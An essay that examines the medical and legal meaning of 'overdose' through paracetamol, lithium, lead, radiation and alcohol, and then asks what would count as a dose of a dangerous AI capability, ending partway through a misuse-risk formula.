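# Does the idea of an overdose apply to dangerous AI capabilities?

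## What "overdose" means, and how drugs differ from poisons

An overdose is a harmful amount of something that has an accepted use at a smaller amount. The word comes from medicine and implies that the person could have taken an ordinary dose instead. English speakers therefore use it for drugs and hardly ever for poisons. Someone who swallows forty sleeping pills has taken an overdose, while someone who drinks weedkiller has taken poison. But most poisons, including weedkiller, are also harmless in small enough amounts, so having a harmless dose cannot be what distinguishes drugs from poisons.

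People have begun to treat advanced AI in a similar way. Companies and governments worry about models that could break into computer systems on their own, help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out AI research without human researchers. Several have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. A capability threshold looks much like a maximum dose. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what doctors and toxicologists mean by a dose, a margin and a poison.

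### Paracelsus and the middling dose

Toxicology's best-known maxim, "the dose makes the poison", reverses the emphasis of a line by Paracelsus, a Swiss physician and alchemist who died in 1541. Herbalists had attacked him for treating syphilis with poisons, and he answered them in 1538 in the third of his *Seven Defences*, which was not printed until 1564. Aronson (2019), in *When I Use a Word . . . “Nothing is not a poison”*, translates the key line as "Only the dose determines that a thing is not a poison." Paracelsus was defending a doctor's right to use dangerous materials by arguing that the dose makes them acceptable. Wilks makes the same point in *Bringing Chemistry to Medicine*: poisons can become medicines because toxicity depends on dose.

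It is harder to say how widely Paracelsus meant this to apply. Just before the famous line, he says that "alle ding", every thing, is a poison. Aronson points out that "things" was also his technical term for mercury, sulphur and salt, the three principles of his medicine, so he may have meant only his own remedies. Other passages in the same text support a broader reading. Paracelsus calls every purgative a poison if the doctor ignores the dose, and he suggests that even food and drink are poisonous in excess. Hedesan traces the idea through seven of his writings and finds it richer than earlier scholars had recognised.

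There is therefore reason to be cautious about treating the maxim as a law of nature. Taken literally, it means that every substance has some harmless dose, which nobody in 1538 could have shown. Substances said to have no safe level would be counterexamples. Paracelsus did have the idea of a range. He wrote that the dose should be neither too large nor too small, and that "He who uses a middling dose will not cause poisoning." Aronson thinks we can't tell from the text whether Paracelsus understood the full relation between dose and effect. The nature of that relation only began to become clear 300 years later.

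### Curves and margins

Pharmacologists now draw that relation as one of two kinds of dose-response curve. One shows how a drug's effect on a single patient, such as a fall in blood pressure, grows with the dose. The other shows the share of a population that responds at each dose. That share rises gradually from almost none to almost all, because people differ in weight, kidney function, genes and what else they have taken.

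Pharmacologists usually summarise a population curve by the dose at which half of the group responds, because the middle of the curve is the easiest part to estimate. This dose is called the median effective dose (ED50) for a benefit such as pain relief, the median toxic dose (TD50) for a chosen harm, and the median lethal dose (LD50) for death. The LD50 generally comes from animals. The therapeutic index is the TD50 divided by the ED50. Animal studies often use the LD50 in place of the TD50, which makes a drug look safer, because most drugs cause harm at doses well below those that kill.

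A large index sounds reassuring, but it can mislead. One common formula for the share of people who respond to a dose D is

P(D) = Dⁿ / (Dⁿ + D₅₀ⁿ)

where D₅₀ is the median dose and n sets how steep the curve is. Take an imaginary drug with an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg, so that its index is 10. If n is 4 for both curves, a dose of about 32 mg helps 99 people in 100 and harms about one. If n is 2, helping 99 in 100 takes roughly 100 mg, and that dose harms almost half of them. The index is the same in both cases. A prescriber needs to know the slopes as well.

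The formula also gives some response at every dose above zero, however small. This follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence about whether a real drug has a threshold dose, below which the harm does not occur.

### Paracetamol, and drugs with less room

The figures below use the example of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US), a drug that most households own, and are for a 70 kg adult.

| Amount | What it marks |
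|---|---|
| 1 g | an ordinary single dose, two tablets |
| 4 g in a day | the usual maximum |
| 5.25 g in a day (75 mg per kg) | the point above which British guidance calls for a medical assessment |
| 10.5 g at once (150 mg per kg) | serious liver damage becomes a real possibility |
| 17.5 g at once (250 mg per kg) | serious liver damage is likely without treatment |

In trials of pain after surgery, about half of the patients who take 1 g get good relief, so 1 g is a rough ED50. With 17.5 g as an equally rough TD50, the therapeutic index is about 17. Someone with toothache who is already taking the daily maximum of 4 g has a much smaller margin, because 10.5 g is only 2.6 times that dose.

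The chemistry gives a reason to expect a threshold for liver failure. The liver disposes of most of a dose harmlessly but turns a small share into a reactive by-product, NAPQI, which a protective molecule, glutathione, neutralises. A big overdose uses up glutathione faster than the liver can replace it, and the leftover NAPQI kills liver cells. The antidote, acetylcysteine, works mainly by restoring the supply of glutathione. The daily limit on the packet is instead a dose whose risk regulators judge low enough to allow. That risk is above zero. When healthy volunteers took 4 g a day for two weeks, a third or more showed a temporary rise in liver enzymes, a sign of mild strain.

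Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has a much narrower margin between a helpful dose and a toxic one. Doctors commonly aim for 0.4 to 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood serum, and toxic symptoms such as coarse tremor and confusion usually begin above 1.5. A patient who becomes dehydrated or starts taking ibuprofen can exceed that level without taking extra tablets, because the kidneys then clear lithium more slowly. Digoxin, a heart drug from the foxglove, has a similarly narrow margin. With both drugs, doctors check the amount in the blood as well as the amount prescribed. Here, "dose" means the amount of something that reaches whatever it affects, and the number of tablets is only a guide to that amount.

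This is also why toxicologists distinguish hazard from exposure. A hazard is a capacity to do harm. Exposure is how many people come into contact with the hazard, how much of it they contact, and for how long. Without exposure, the hazard harms nobody. *Criminal Matters* (2007), an online copy of an old manual on chemical evidence, gives the example of *Cocculus indicus* berries. The kernel is poisonous, but the pod around it does not dissolve in the stomach, so a person who swallows the berry whole is unharmed. The kernel's potency, meaning how much effect a given dose has, is unchanged, but none of the poison reaches the body. Paracetamol regulation also works by limiting exposure. Since 1998, ordinary British shops have sold it in packs of at most 16 tablets, or 8 g, which reduces how much people keep at home without changing the drug itself.

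### What has to be true before something counts as an overdose

Paracetamol fits the word so well that it is easy to overlook how much has to be in place:

1. There is an amount, and someone can measure it.
2. Some range of that amount has an accepted use, at a risk people are willing to run.
3. The harm comes from going above that range.
4. Someone can know where the limit lies and keep to it.

Cases that don't meet one of these conditions tend to get another name. A patient with an allergy who collapses after an ordinary dose of penicillin has had an adverse reaction, because the harm did not come from taking too much. Two drugs that are dangerous only together produce an interaction. Newspapers often call both overdoses, and doctors have reason to object, because taking less would prevent an overdose but is the wrong advice for an allergy.

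Many chemotherapy drugs damage healthy tissue at the doses that treat the tumour, and most patients feel it. Oncologists still rightly speak of an overdose when a pump delivers five times the intended amount. So a dose below the limit can be harmful, as long as its benefit justifies the harm. Whether it does is a judgement about the use as much as a fact about the drug, and the judgement can differ between countries. British hospitals give diamorphine (heroin) for severe pain, but American law recognises no medical use for it.

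Street opioids test the condition that the limit be known. An anaesthetist can keep to the accepted range for fentanyl, but someone who buys an unmarked pill does not know what is in it. A person who returns to heroin after some months without it may die from what used to be a normal amount. People reasonably call these deaths overdoses, since a limit exists and somebody could know it. But the word is of no practical use to the buyer, who has no known dose to stay under. This is why knowledge of the limit stays on the list, even though "overdose" would keep its basic meaning without it.

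### Poison as a label

Definitions of "poison" do not draw the line between drugs and poisons that ordinary speech seems to assume. Tanner's *Memoranda on Poisons* quotes a Dr Guy, who defines a poison as a substance that can destroy life by its own inherent qualities, without acting mechanically. This excludes a cherry stone that lodges in the appendix, and Tanner also excludes boiling water because it kills by heat. But the definition specifies no amount, so it covers most medicines and common salt. Tanner notes on the same page that most medicines are poisonous in improper doses and that salt has caused death.

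In practice people seem to reserve the word "poison" for substances that do serious harm in small amounts and that nobody has a good reason to take. Potency is a property of the substance, but whether there is a good reason to take it depends on medicine and custom, which change. When the manual copied in *Criminal Matters* was new, arsenic, antimony and strychnine were all recognised drugs, so a chemist who found one of them in a corpse had to consider whether a doctor had given it as treatment. Cyanide was never used much in medicine, but apple pips yield a little of it. The manual tells of a barrister, whom colleagues long called "Apple-pip Kelly", who argued unsuccessfully that the prussic acid in a dead body had come from chewing apple pips.

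Botulinum toxin is the hardest substance to classify as either a drug or a poison. It is made by a bacterium and kills by blocking the nerve signals to the muscles used for breathing. Weight for weight it is about the most lethal substance known, and an injection of less than a millionth of a gram would probably kill an adult. American regulators approved it in 1989 for disorders of the eye muscles, and doctors now also inject it for migraine, muscle spasms and frown lines. Doses are measured in units, and one unit is the median lethal dose for mice, the amount that kills half of a group. Treating frown lines takes 20 units. The lethal dose for an adult, extrapolated from monkeys, is around 2,500 to 3,000 units, more than a hundred times as much.

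On that crude measure, botulinum toxin, the deadliest of poisons, has a wider margin than lithium. The comparison is loose because the botulinum figure is based on deaths and the lithium figure on earlier symptoms, but it shows that potency and margin are separate properties. A very potent substance can be manageable if people can measure it finely enough. Whether people call the harm an overdose or poisoning then depends on the setting. They call it an overdose when a clinic injects ten times the intended amount of the toxin, and food poisoning when a family falls ill from the same toxin in badly canned beans.

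### "Poison or other noxious thing"

The Offences Against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to administer a poison or other "noxious thing" with certain intentions, so English judges have had to decide how much quantity matters. In *R v Hennah* (1877), a man had given a young woman two figs dosed with cantharides, an irritant from beetles. The fig a chemist examined contained at most a grain and a half of it, about a tenth of a gram, which on the evidence was too little to affect anyone. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn held that the thing was not noxious in the quantity given, and the charge failed.

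*R v Cramp* (1880) concerned the opposite situation. The defendant had given a woman a bottle of oil of juniper to bring on a miscarriage and told her to drink it in two halves. Doctors used five to twenty drops of the oil as a diuretic. Half the bottle was at least 250 drops, over twelve times the top of that range, and it made her violently sick. According to *Criminal Matters*, Lord Coleridge treated the matter as "a question of the quantity and the circumstances", and the court held that a thing can be noxious in a large amount even if a small amount does good, which is close to a definition of an overdose, apart from the criminal intent in this case.

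Lord Widgery later seemed to take the opposite view in *R v Cato* (1976), a heroin case, when he said that an article is not noxious merely because it could do harm in an overdose. In *R v Marcus* (1981), the defendant had put powdered sedatives into a neighbour's milk bottles, and her counsel argued that a harmless substance cannot become noxious through excess. The judges replied that, on that view, she could have put in fifty tablets, a potentially lethal amount, and committed no offence. They told juries to consider both the quality and the quantity of what was actually administered, and they declined to read *Cato* as a general rule about substances that are harmless in small amounts. The two cases are reasonably consistent, because a sedating dose in a neighbour's milk is noxious even though a bottle of sedatives on a shelf is not noxious just because someone might misuse it.

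The Court of Appeal confirmed that approach in *Veysey v R* (2019), a case about a prisoner who threw urine at prison officers. The case also shows that "noxious" is wider than "toxic". A toxicologist testified for the defence that urine is not intrinsically harmful in a healthy person, but the judges upheld the convictions because a substance that is merely unwholesome can count as noxious.

The law may be different for recognised poisons. In *Cramp*, Mr Justice Field thought that giving a known poison could be an offence even in a quantity "so small as to be incapable of doing harm". Mr Justice Stephen said only that this was "possibly" so. Neither remark was needed to decide the case, because the court treated oil of juniper as a noxious thing. But the judges in *R v Cluderay* had already held that giving someone a whole cocculus pod was administering poison, even though the pod would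 pass through the body intact. The rule Field suggested would disregard quantity, but he assumed that a poison can have a harmless quantity. Classing a substance as a poison, or even banning it, therefore does not settle whether there is a dose below which it does no harm.

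## What it means to say that there is no safe level

The claims "there is no safe level of lead" and "there is no safe level of alcohol" rest on different evidence and lead to different advice, partly because "safe" can mean three things. A dose may be called safe because it causes no harm, because nobody has observed harm at it, or because people judge its risk to be acceptable. People who argue about "no safe level" are often using different senses of "safe".

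### Three meanings of "safe"

To claim that a particular harm has a threshold dose is to claim that, below that dose, the harm occurs in no one exposed, including infants and people with failing kidneys. An experiment alone cannot establish this, because a finite group cannot distinguish zero risk from a risk too small to detect. Knowing how the harm occurs helps. For example, the case for a threshold for liver failure from paracetamol rests largely on chemistry rather than on counts of patients.

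Toxicologists usually make a weaker claim. They give groups of animals different doses, compare each group with an undosed one, and note the highest dose at which they see no significant increase in harm. This is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Regulators commonly divide the NOAEL by 100 to get a limit for people, with a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people.

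The NOAEL depends on the experiment as well as the substance. If none of 10 animals in a group falls ill, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard. With 50 healthy animals, it could still be 6%. A small study therefore tends to produce a higher NOAEL than a large one. Many regulators now prefer the benchmark dose, which does not imply that lower doses are harmless. Statisticians fit a curve to the data and use it to estimate the dose that causes a specified small amount of harm.

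In the remaining sense of the word, a thing is "safe" if people judge its risks to be acceptable. William Lowrance gave this definition in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). He separated measuring a risk, which is work for scientists, from judging whether it is acceptable, which is not up to scientists alone. Under his definition, a substance with no threshold dose can still have a safe level, called an acceptable level here.

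The philosophers Möller, Hansson and Peterson (2006) thought Lowrance's account left something out. In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* they distinguished absolute safety, where there is no risk of harm, from relative safety, where the risk is low enough to tolerate. They also argued that safety depends on how well people know the risk. Suppose two drugs each have an estimated one-in-10,000 chance of causing a fatal reaction, but one estimate comes from ten million patients and the other from rats. It seems wrong to call the drugs equally safe. Lowrance could reply that sensible people already consider uncertainty when deciding what to accept, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. But a single estimate of the risk isn't enough to settle whether something is safe on either account.

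### Lead, where the observed harm reaches ordinary doses

In 1925 the US surgeon general called a meeting on whether it was safe to add tetraethyl lead to petrol. Robert Kehoe, chief medical officer of the Ethyl Corporation, said the question was "whether a certain concentration of lead is dangerous" (recounted in Lanphear et al., 2024, a review of lead poisoning). That was a respectable question in toxicology. But Kehoe also argued that governments should not prohibit the additive until someone had shown that exhaust emissions were toxic, which treats a lack of observed harm as proof that no harm occurs.

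Doctors measure lead in micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). Before 1970, American doctors regarded 60 as the start of undue exposure, a level that often comes with colic, anaemia or brain damage. Health officials cut the figure to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991 as evidence of harm at lower levels accumulated. This harm was hard to detect partly because almost everyone had a lot of lead in their blood. The average in the national health survey was about 15 in 1976, so researchers had few lightly exposed children for comparison.

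Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*, tried to get around this by pooling seven studies from the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. They had data on 1,333 children whom researchers had followed from birth or infancy, and whose IQ most of the studies had tested between about five and seven years of age. After adjusting for the study site, birth weight, the mother's IQ and education, and the quality of the home environment, they found that this formula fitted well:

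IQ points lost = 2.70 × ln(b₂ / b₁)

where blood lead rises from b₁ to b₂ and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling costs about 1.9 points, wherever it starts. The first few micrograms therefore do the most damage per microgram.

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

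The team found no evidence of a threshold, which is weaker than evidence that no threshold exists. Their formula also cannot hold down to zero, because it would give an infinite loss for any rise from zero. Only 103 of the children had measured levels that always stayed below 7.5, and 69 of those came from Rochester, New York. No one could have recruited a truly unexposed group, because people today carry 10 to 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people did before industry, according to Lanphear's review. There might be a threshold below every modern child's blood lead level, but it would be no use as a limit.

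Claire Ernhart, originally one of the collaborators, disputed the analysis in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006). She objected that the team had concentrated on lead measured close to the time of the IQ test, which had the strongest association with IQ. That association might partly reflect family circumstances that the adjustments had missed. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had agreed in advance, with Ernhart, to use whichever measure best predicted IQ. Agreeing in advance prevents fishing for a result, but this rule still favours the largest estimate. The choice seems to have made little difference. From the 5th to the 95th percentile of each measure, the estimated loss was 7.1 IQ points with lead at the time of the test, 6.2 with the lifetime average, 6.1 with the peak and 4.4 with early childhood lead.

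Doubts about the lowest levels are harder to dismiss. Van Landingham (2020) reanalysed the same studies and concluded that other influences on IQ might exceed or hide any effect of lead below 5 µg/dL, while acknowledging limitations in the data. Other critics suspected that the steep slope at low levels was a statistical artefact. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead*, a review of later research, responds that straight lines fitted only to the low range are also steeper. It also cites a group of 261 children, averaging 1.7 µg/dL, in which those with more lead had lower IQs. The evidence for harm well below 10 µg/dL is good, but the exact shape of the curve below about 2 µg/dL is much less certain.

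The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now uses a reference value of 3.5 µg/dL for lead in children's blood. This is an action level, and the CDC warns that a child below it is not necessarily free from harm. The agency sets the value at the 97.5th percentile for American children aged one to five, so about one child in 40 was at or above it at the time. If every child's blood lead halved, the next revision would halve the value too, without any new finding about toxicity. At 3.5, the agency recommends a search for the source of the lead, advice on diet and further tests. At 45, doctors may add drugs that remove lead from the body.

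The threshold is still useful for setting priorities. *Testing a lead take-home intervention in the homes of lead-exposed construction workers* (Peters, 2026) studied nine households around Boston and found two children above it, one of them at 27.1. A child with a result like that should get help first, even though a child at 3.4 may also be harmed.

### Radiation, where a model covers the lowest doses

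The evidence on radiation mostly comes from doses larger than people ordinarily receive, so researchers use a model to estimate the risk of smaller ones. Under the linear no-threshold model, the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. A common working figure is a 5% chance of fatal cancer for every 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), a unit that adjusts the energy absorbed for its effect on the body. At that rate, a chest X-ray of about 0.02 mSv carries a risk of one in a million, and an abdominal CT scan of about 10 mSv carries a risk of one in 2,000.

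The main evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, whose cancer rates rise with dose. Grant and colleagues (2017) found a roughly straight line for women but an upward curve for men, which would make low doses less harmful per unit than the model implies. Support also comes from people who received their doses slowly. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray, which for this kind of radiation is about 1,000 mSv. The estimated slope was steeper, though less certain, among workers who received less than a tenth of a gray.

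There is also a physical argument. Radiation passes through tissue in separate tracks, so a lower dose hits fewer cells but does the same damage to each cell it hits. If a single track can start a cancer, no dose is too small to start one.

Sceptics reply that cells repair most DNA damage, and perhaps do it better when the damage comes slowly. The French academies of sciences and medicine made this case in 2005. In Kerala, India, where the coastal sand is naturally radioactive, Nair and colleagues (2009) followed nearly 70,000 residents and found no excess cancer from the radiation, although their margin of error could not rule out a modest excess. Some sceptics even think small doses are beneficial. But repair produces a threshold only if it is perfect below some dose, so showing that it usually works is not enough.

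More data may not settle this soon. Suppose 20% of people die of cancer anyway, and the working figure of 5% per 1,000 mSv is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 1,000 mSv, a study would need about 1,000 exposed people and as many in a comparison group. For 100 mSv it would need about 100,000 in each group, and for 10 mSv about 10 million. Small differences in smoking between the groups would easily hide an effect that small. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, describes the same difficulty in distinguishing cancers caused by low doses from other cancers.

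American regulators have had to choose a rule anyway. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021) rejected three petitions against the model. One commissioner wrote that the agency should not weaken dose limits "without convincing scientific evidence that low doses of radiation are not harmful". This puts the burden of proof on those who claim that low doses are safe, the opposite of Kehoe's approach.

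In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to "reconsider reliance on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the American Institute of Physics, the order described the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". In the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), Huff, a nuclear engineer, argued that the commissioners needed better data before loosening the regulations.

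The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reconsidered the linear model and kept it. Its July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, would also keep the main annual limits at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. But it would remove the separate duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. It would also narrow where the linear model applies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Commission planned to issue final rules in November 2026.

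The Commission says its exposure limits are well below the levels associated with health effects (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). That is fine as a statement about observed harm, but on the Commission's own model, a year at the public limit of 1 mSv adds a one-in-20,000 risk of fatal cancer. The limit is an acceptable level, and calling it a threshold for harm would contradict the model the Commission has just decided to keep.

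### Alcohol, and the safe level of driving

In August 2018 the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the causes of death and illness, reported in *The Lancet* that the least harmful amount of alcohol for health was zero. The uncertainty range went up to 0.8 drinks a week, counting 10 grams of alcohol as one drink. Many newspapers reported that there was no safe level of drinking.

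The absolute numbers are less alarming. Out of 100,000 people who don't drink, about 914 develop one of 23 alcohol-related conditions in a year. The figure rises to 918 for people who have one drink a day, 977 for two and 1,252 for five. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, calculated that about 25,000 people would have to have one drink a day, or 10 grams of alcohol, for a year for one of them to have an extra health problem. Together they would drink the equivalent of about 400,000 bottles of gin.

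Spiegelhalter did not think the lack of a safe level was an argument for giving up alcohol. He said that there is no safe level of driving either, or of living, and that governments do not tell people to stay off the roads. He accepted that low doses do some harm but denied that this makes the risk unacceptable. His reasoning is sound within limits. Drivers and drinkers get something in return for the risk, and mostly choose it. A toddler who swallows lead dust gets nothing from it, so the comparison with driving does not support tolerating lead.

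In 2022 the project published new estimates by age and region, and zero was no longer the best amount for everyone. The amount with the lowest risk ranged from zero to 0.6 drinks a day for people aged 15 to 39, and from about 0.1 to 1.9 for people over 40. Injuries account for much of the harm that alcohol does to the young, while older people are more likely to have heart disease, which light drinking appeared to reduce.

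Researchers still dispute whether light drinking protects the heart. Some non-drinkers gave up because they were already ill, which makes drinkers look healthier. Studies that use genetic differences in place of reported drinking tend to find little or no benefit. In December 2024 a committee of the US National Academies nevertheless concluded, with moderate certainty, that moderate drinkers have a lower death rate than people who have never drunk. It also found that they have a higher risk of breast cancer. "No safe level" is therefore incomplete without a specified harm, because alcohol could raise the risk of breast cancer at any dose and still have a best amount above zero for overall health.

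### Individual thresholds that disappear in a crowd

A population can lack a threshold even if every person in it has one. Suppose each person has a sharp limit on how much of something they can take without harm, and that the limit varies from person to person. The population has a threshold only if there is some dose that even the most sensitive person can take safely. If people's limits run all the way down to zero, every increase in dose harms somebody new.

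This becomes more likely when the agent adds to a process already under way. Crump, Hoel, Langley and Peto made the argument for cancer in 1976. People get cancer without the chemical in question, so some process is already producing it. If the chemical feeds the same process, its dose d comes on top of a background b, and the extra risk is

F(b + d) − F(b) ≈ f(b) × d

Here F is the share of people whose tolerance is at or below a given total, and f(b) measures how many people have tolerances close to the present background. As long as f(b) is above zero, a small extra dose produces proportional extra harm. This holds for almost any shape of F, because a short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

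The US National Research Council extended this reasoning beyond cancer in *Science and Decisions* (2009). It advised regulators not to assume that other diseases have thresholds, because most people are exposed to many things at once and some are already close to illness. Rhomberg and colleagues (2011) objected that an agent often acts through a different process from the one that causes the background cases. They also argued that variation between people makes a dose-response curve shallower without necessarily removing its threshold. Both objections are fair, because the council's argument requires either that some people's tolerances are as low as the present background level or that the agent adds to the same process, and neither can be assumed.

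Suppose 10,000 people attempt a task that needs a score of 100. Their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 38 of them succeed. If everyone gets one extra point, people who scored 70 still fail, but the few who were just short of 100 now succeed, and the total rises to about 47. Five extra points raise it to about 98, and ten to about 228. Each person's threshold is the number of points they were short, and no increase is too small to matter if the group is large enough.

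The same arithmetic applies to lead. On a scale where the average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, about 228 children in 10,000 score below 70. If every child lost 3.9 points, the estimated effect of blood lead rising from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, that number would rise to about 409. Most parents would not notice a loss of four points in their child, but a school system would see the 181 additional children scoring below 70.

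How far we can trust such results depends on the tail of the curve, where there are the fewest people to measure. If the standard deviation in the task example were 12 instead of 15, about four people would succeed at first and about six with the extra point. If nobody scored above 90, the first nine points would have no effect and the group would have a real threshold. One small trial would probably show no effect either, because in a group of 100 people drawn from the original distribution, the extra point raises the expected number of successes only from 0.38 to 0.47.

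### Many small chances

A population can also lack a threshold when nobody has a personal limit at all. Suppose each exposure has the same small chance p of causing a disaster, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one disaster in n exposures is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of disaster per exposure, p, is one in a million, a thousand exposures give a risk of about 0.1%. A million exposures give a risk of about 63%, not 100%, because some runs of a million contain more than one disaster and others contain none. When n × p is small, the risk from n exposures is almost exactly n × p, so doubling the exposures doubles the risk.

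Driving has no safe level in roughly this sense. About 12 people die on American roads for every billion miles driven, so an 80-mile trip carries about a one-in-a-million chance that somebody dies. There is no number of trips below which driving is harmless. The physical argument about radiation has the same form, with each track through a cell counting as one exposure, like a single trip.

The two models differ on whether repeated attempts produce more successes. If the 10,000 people in the earlier example tried again with the same scores, the same 38 would succeed, however many times they all tried. More people would succeed only if some gained points or if new people tried. In the model of many small chances, repeated attempts are enough. Real cases often mix the two, since a person may be just below the required score and still have some chance of succeeding at each attempt.

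The formula assumes that p is above zero for every exposure, so it is not evidence against someone who thinks that weak enough exposures are harmless, such as a radiation sceptic who believes the body fully repairs the damage from low doses. It also assumes that p stays constant, but p falls when people learn from near misses and rises when damage builds up.

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster on the first use. If the first use is safe, the machine doesn't have the flaw, so a million uses carry the same one-in-a-million risk as one. The true risk can therefore be far below the formula's figure. It can never exceed n × p, however the exposures are connected, provided that p is right for each of them. With p at one in a million, that limit is a reassuring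 0.1% for a thousand exposures, but it is no help for a million, where it reaches 100%.

A no-threshold response can therefore rise at a constant rate with dose, as in the linear model of radiation, most steeply at low doses, as with lead, or more steeply at higher doses, as in the task example. Someone who knows only that there is no threshold can't tell how large the risk is at a given dose.

### Use and threshold are separate questions

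Whether a substance has an accepted use and whether its harm has a threshold can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Threshold for the harm in brackets | No known threshold for the harm in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted use** | Paracetamol (liver failure) | Medical X-rays (cancer) |
| **No accepted use** | Cyanide (acute poisoning) | Lead in the blood (lower IQ) |

The body can handle small amounts of cyanide, even though people think of it as pure poison. It converts them into a much less harmful compound, much as the liver deals with a normal dose of paracetamol. The European Food Safety Authority considers 20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight tolerable in one day, while fatal doses start at around 500 micrograms per kilogram. Nobody has a reason to take cyanide deliberately, but someone who gets the tolerable amount from almonds or apple pips should come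 to no harm.

On the linear model, every X-ray adds some risk, but doctors order them anyway because a missed fracture or tumour is usually worse. They can still give too much radiation. In 2009 Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, discovered that it had given 206 patients about eight times the intended radiation during brain scans, and some of them had lost patches of hair. Newspapers correctly called these overdoses, because the doses were far above the acceptable level. The term applies even if there is no threshold below which radiation is harmless.

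No amount of lead in the blood is accepted, so people speak of lead poisoning, not a lead overdose. Lead did have accepted uses in paint, water pipes and petrol. Those uses put lead into the blood of children, who got no benefit from it, and the companies that sold the petrol did not have to measure how much ended up there.

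## What would count as a dose of an AI capability

A maximum dose limits how much of something a person takes, but a capability threshold is closer to potency because it concerns what a model can do, however little anyone uses it.

Fentanyl is roughly 100 times as potent as morphine, so doctors give about a hundredth as much. American law puts both drugs on the same list, Schedule II, which governs who may make, prescribe and store them, but doctors decide the dose. Capability thresholds are similar in that they classify a model by what it can do rather than by how much it is used. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, for example, covers models that can give novices meaningful help with making known threats. A model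 that reaches this level needs extra safeguards regardless of how many people use it.

Drug schedules also take account of benefits, which capability thresholds mostly leave out. America puts heroin on a stricter list than fentanyl, which is much more potent, because heroin has no recognised medical use there.

A high capability level alone is not an overdose, just as a vial of fentanyl in a locked hospital cupboard is not one. An overdose requires a dose, and it is not obvious what would count as a dose for a model.

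### Candidates for the dose

The closest equivalent to milligrams of a drug is the number of tokens a model uses on a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers already count them to bill customers. But a token count doesn't show which capability someone used, and a million tokens spent on spreadsheets is not a dose of anything dangerous. The count also doesn't show how much reaches a victim, because the same attack may take five thousand tokens to prepare or fifty million.

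Length of use, in hours a day or in months, is a suitable measure of dose for effects on the users themselves. The number of users is a measure of exposure, and an increase in it can raise the total harm without raising anybody's dose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. In a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people.

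The number of agents running at once is more like the rate of an intravenous drip. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task with little supervision. A hundred agents working for an hour may use as many tokens as one agent working for a hundred hours, but a defender has one hour to notice them instead of about four days.

Permissions are harder to treat as a dose because they don't come in amounts. A developer can let a model read files, send email, spend money or run commands on a live system, but these permissions have no common unit. Limiting them is more like leaving the pod around the *Cocculus indicus* kernel, which blocks the poison without weakening it. A model with no connection to the outside world may be just as capable as one with a bank login.

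The release condition determines who can control the amounts, though it is not an amount either. A company that keeps a model for internal use can cap the number of tokens and agents. Once people can download the weights, nobody can count the tokens or agents.

### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a model of misuse that separates several of these quantities. For each way of doing harm, such as phishing, the expected harm in a year is

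N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. To find the harm that AI adds, they calculate this figure with and without the model, take the difference, and add up the differences for all the ways of doing harm.

Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim £10,000. The expected harm is £100,000 a year. A new AI model then raises attempts to 1,500 a year and the success rate to 2%, so the expected harm grows by £200,000 to £300,000. The extra attempts alone would have added £50,000, and the higher success rate alone £100,000. The other £50,000 comes from the extra attempts also succeeding at the higher rate.

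Of these terms, P is closest to potency and N is closest to dose. The harm per success, h, depends partly on potency, since a more capable model might get further into a company's network, and partly on what the company has to lose. N also partly reflects potency, because one criminal can make far more attempts with a model that needs no human operator. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they estimate the extra attempts as a fraction of the present number, which could be much too low for agents that work at machine speed.

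The model then multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor, s, for the release condition. The factor is 1 for a public API, a service through which any customer can send requests to a model on the developer's computers. For other conditions it has five parts:

s = A × C × T × D + L

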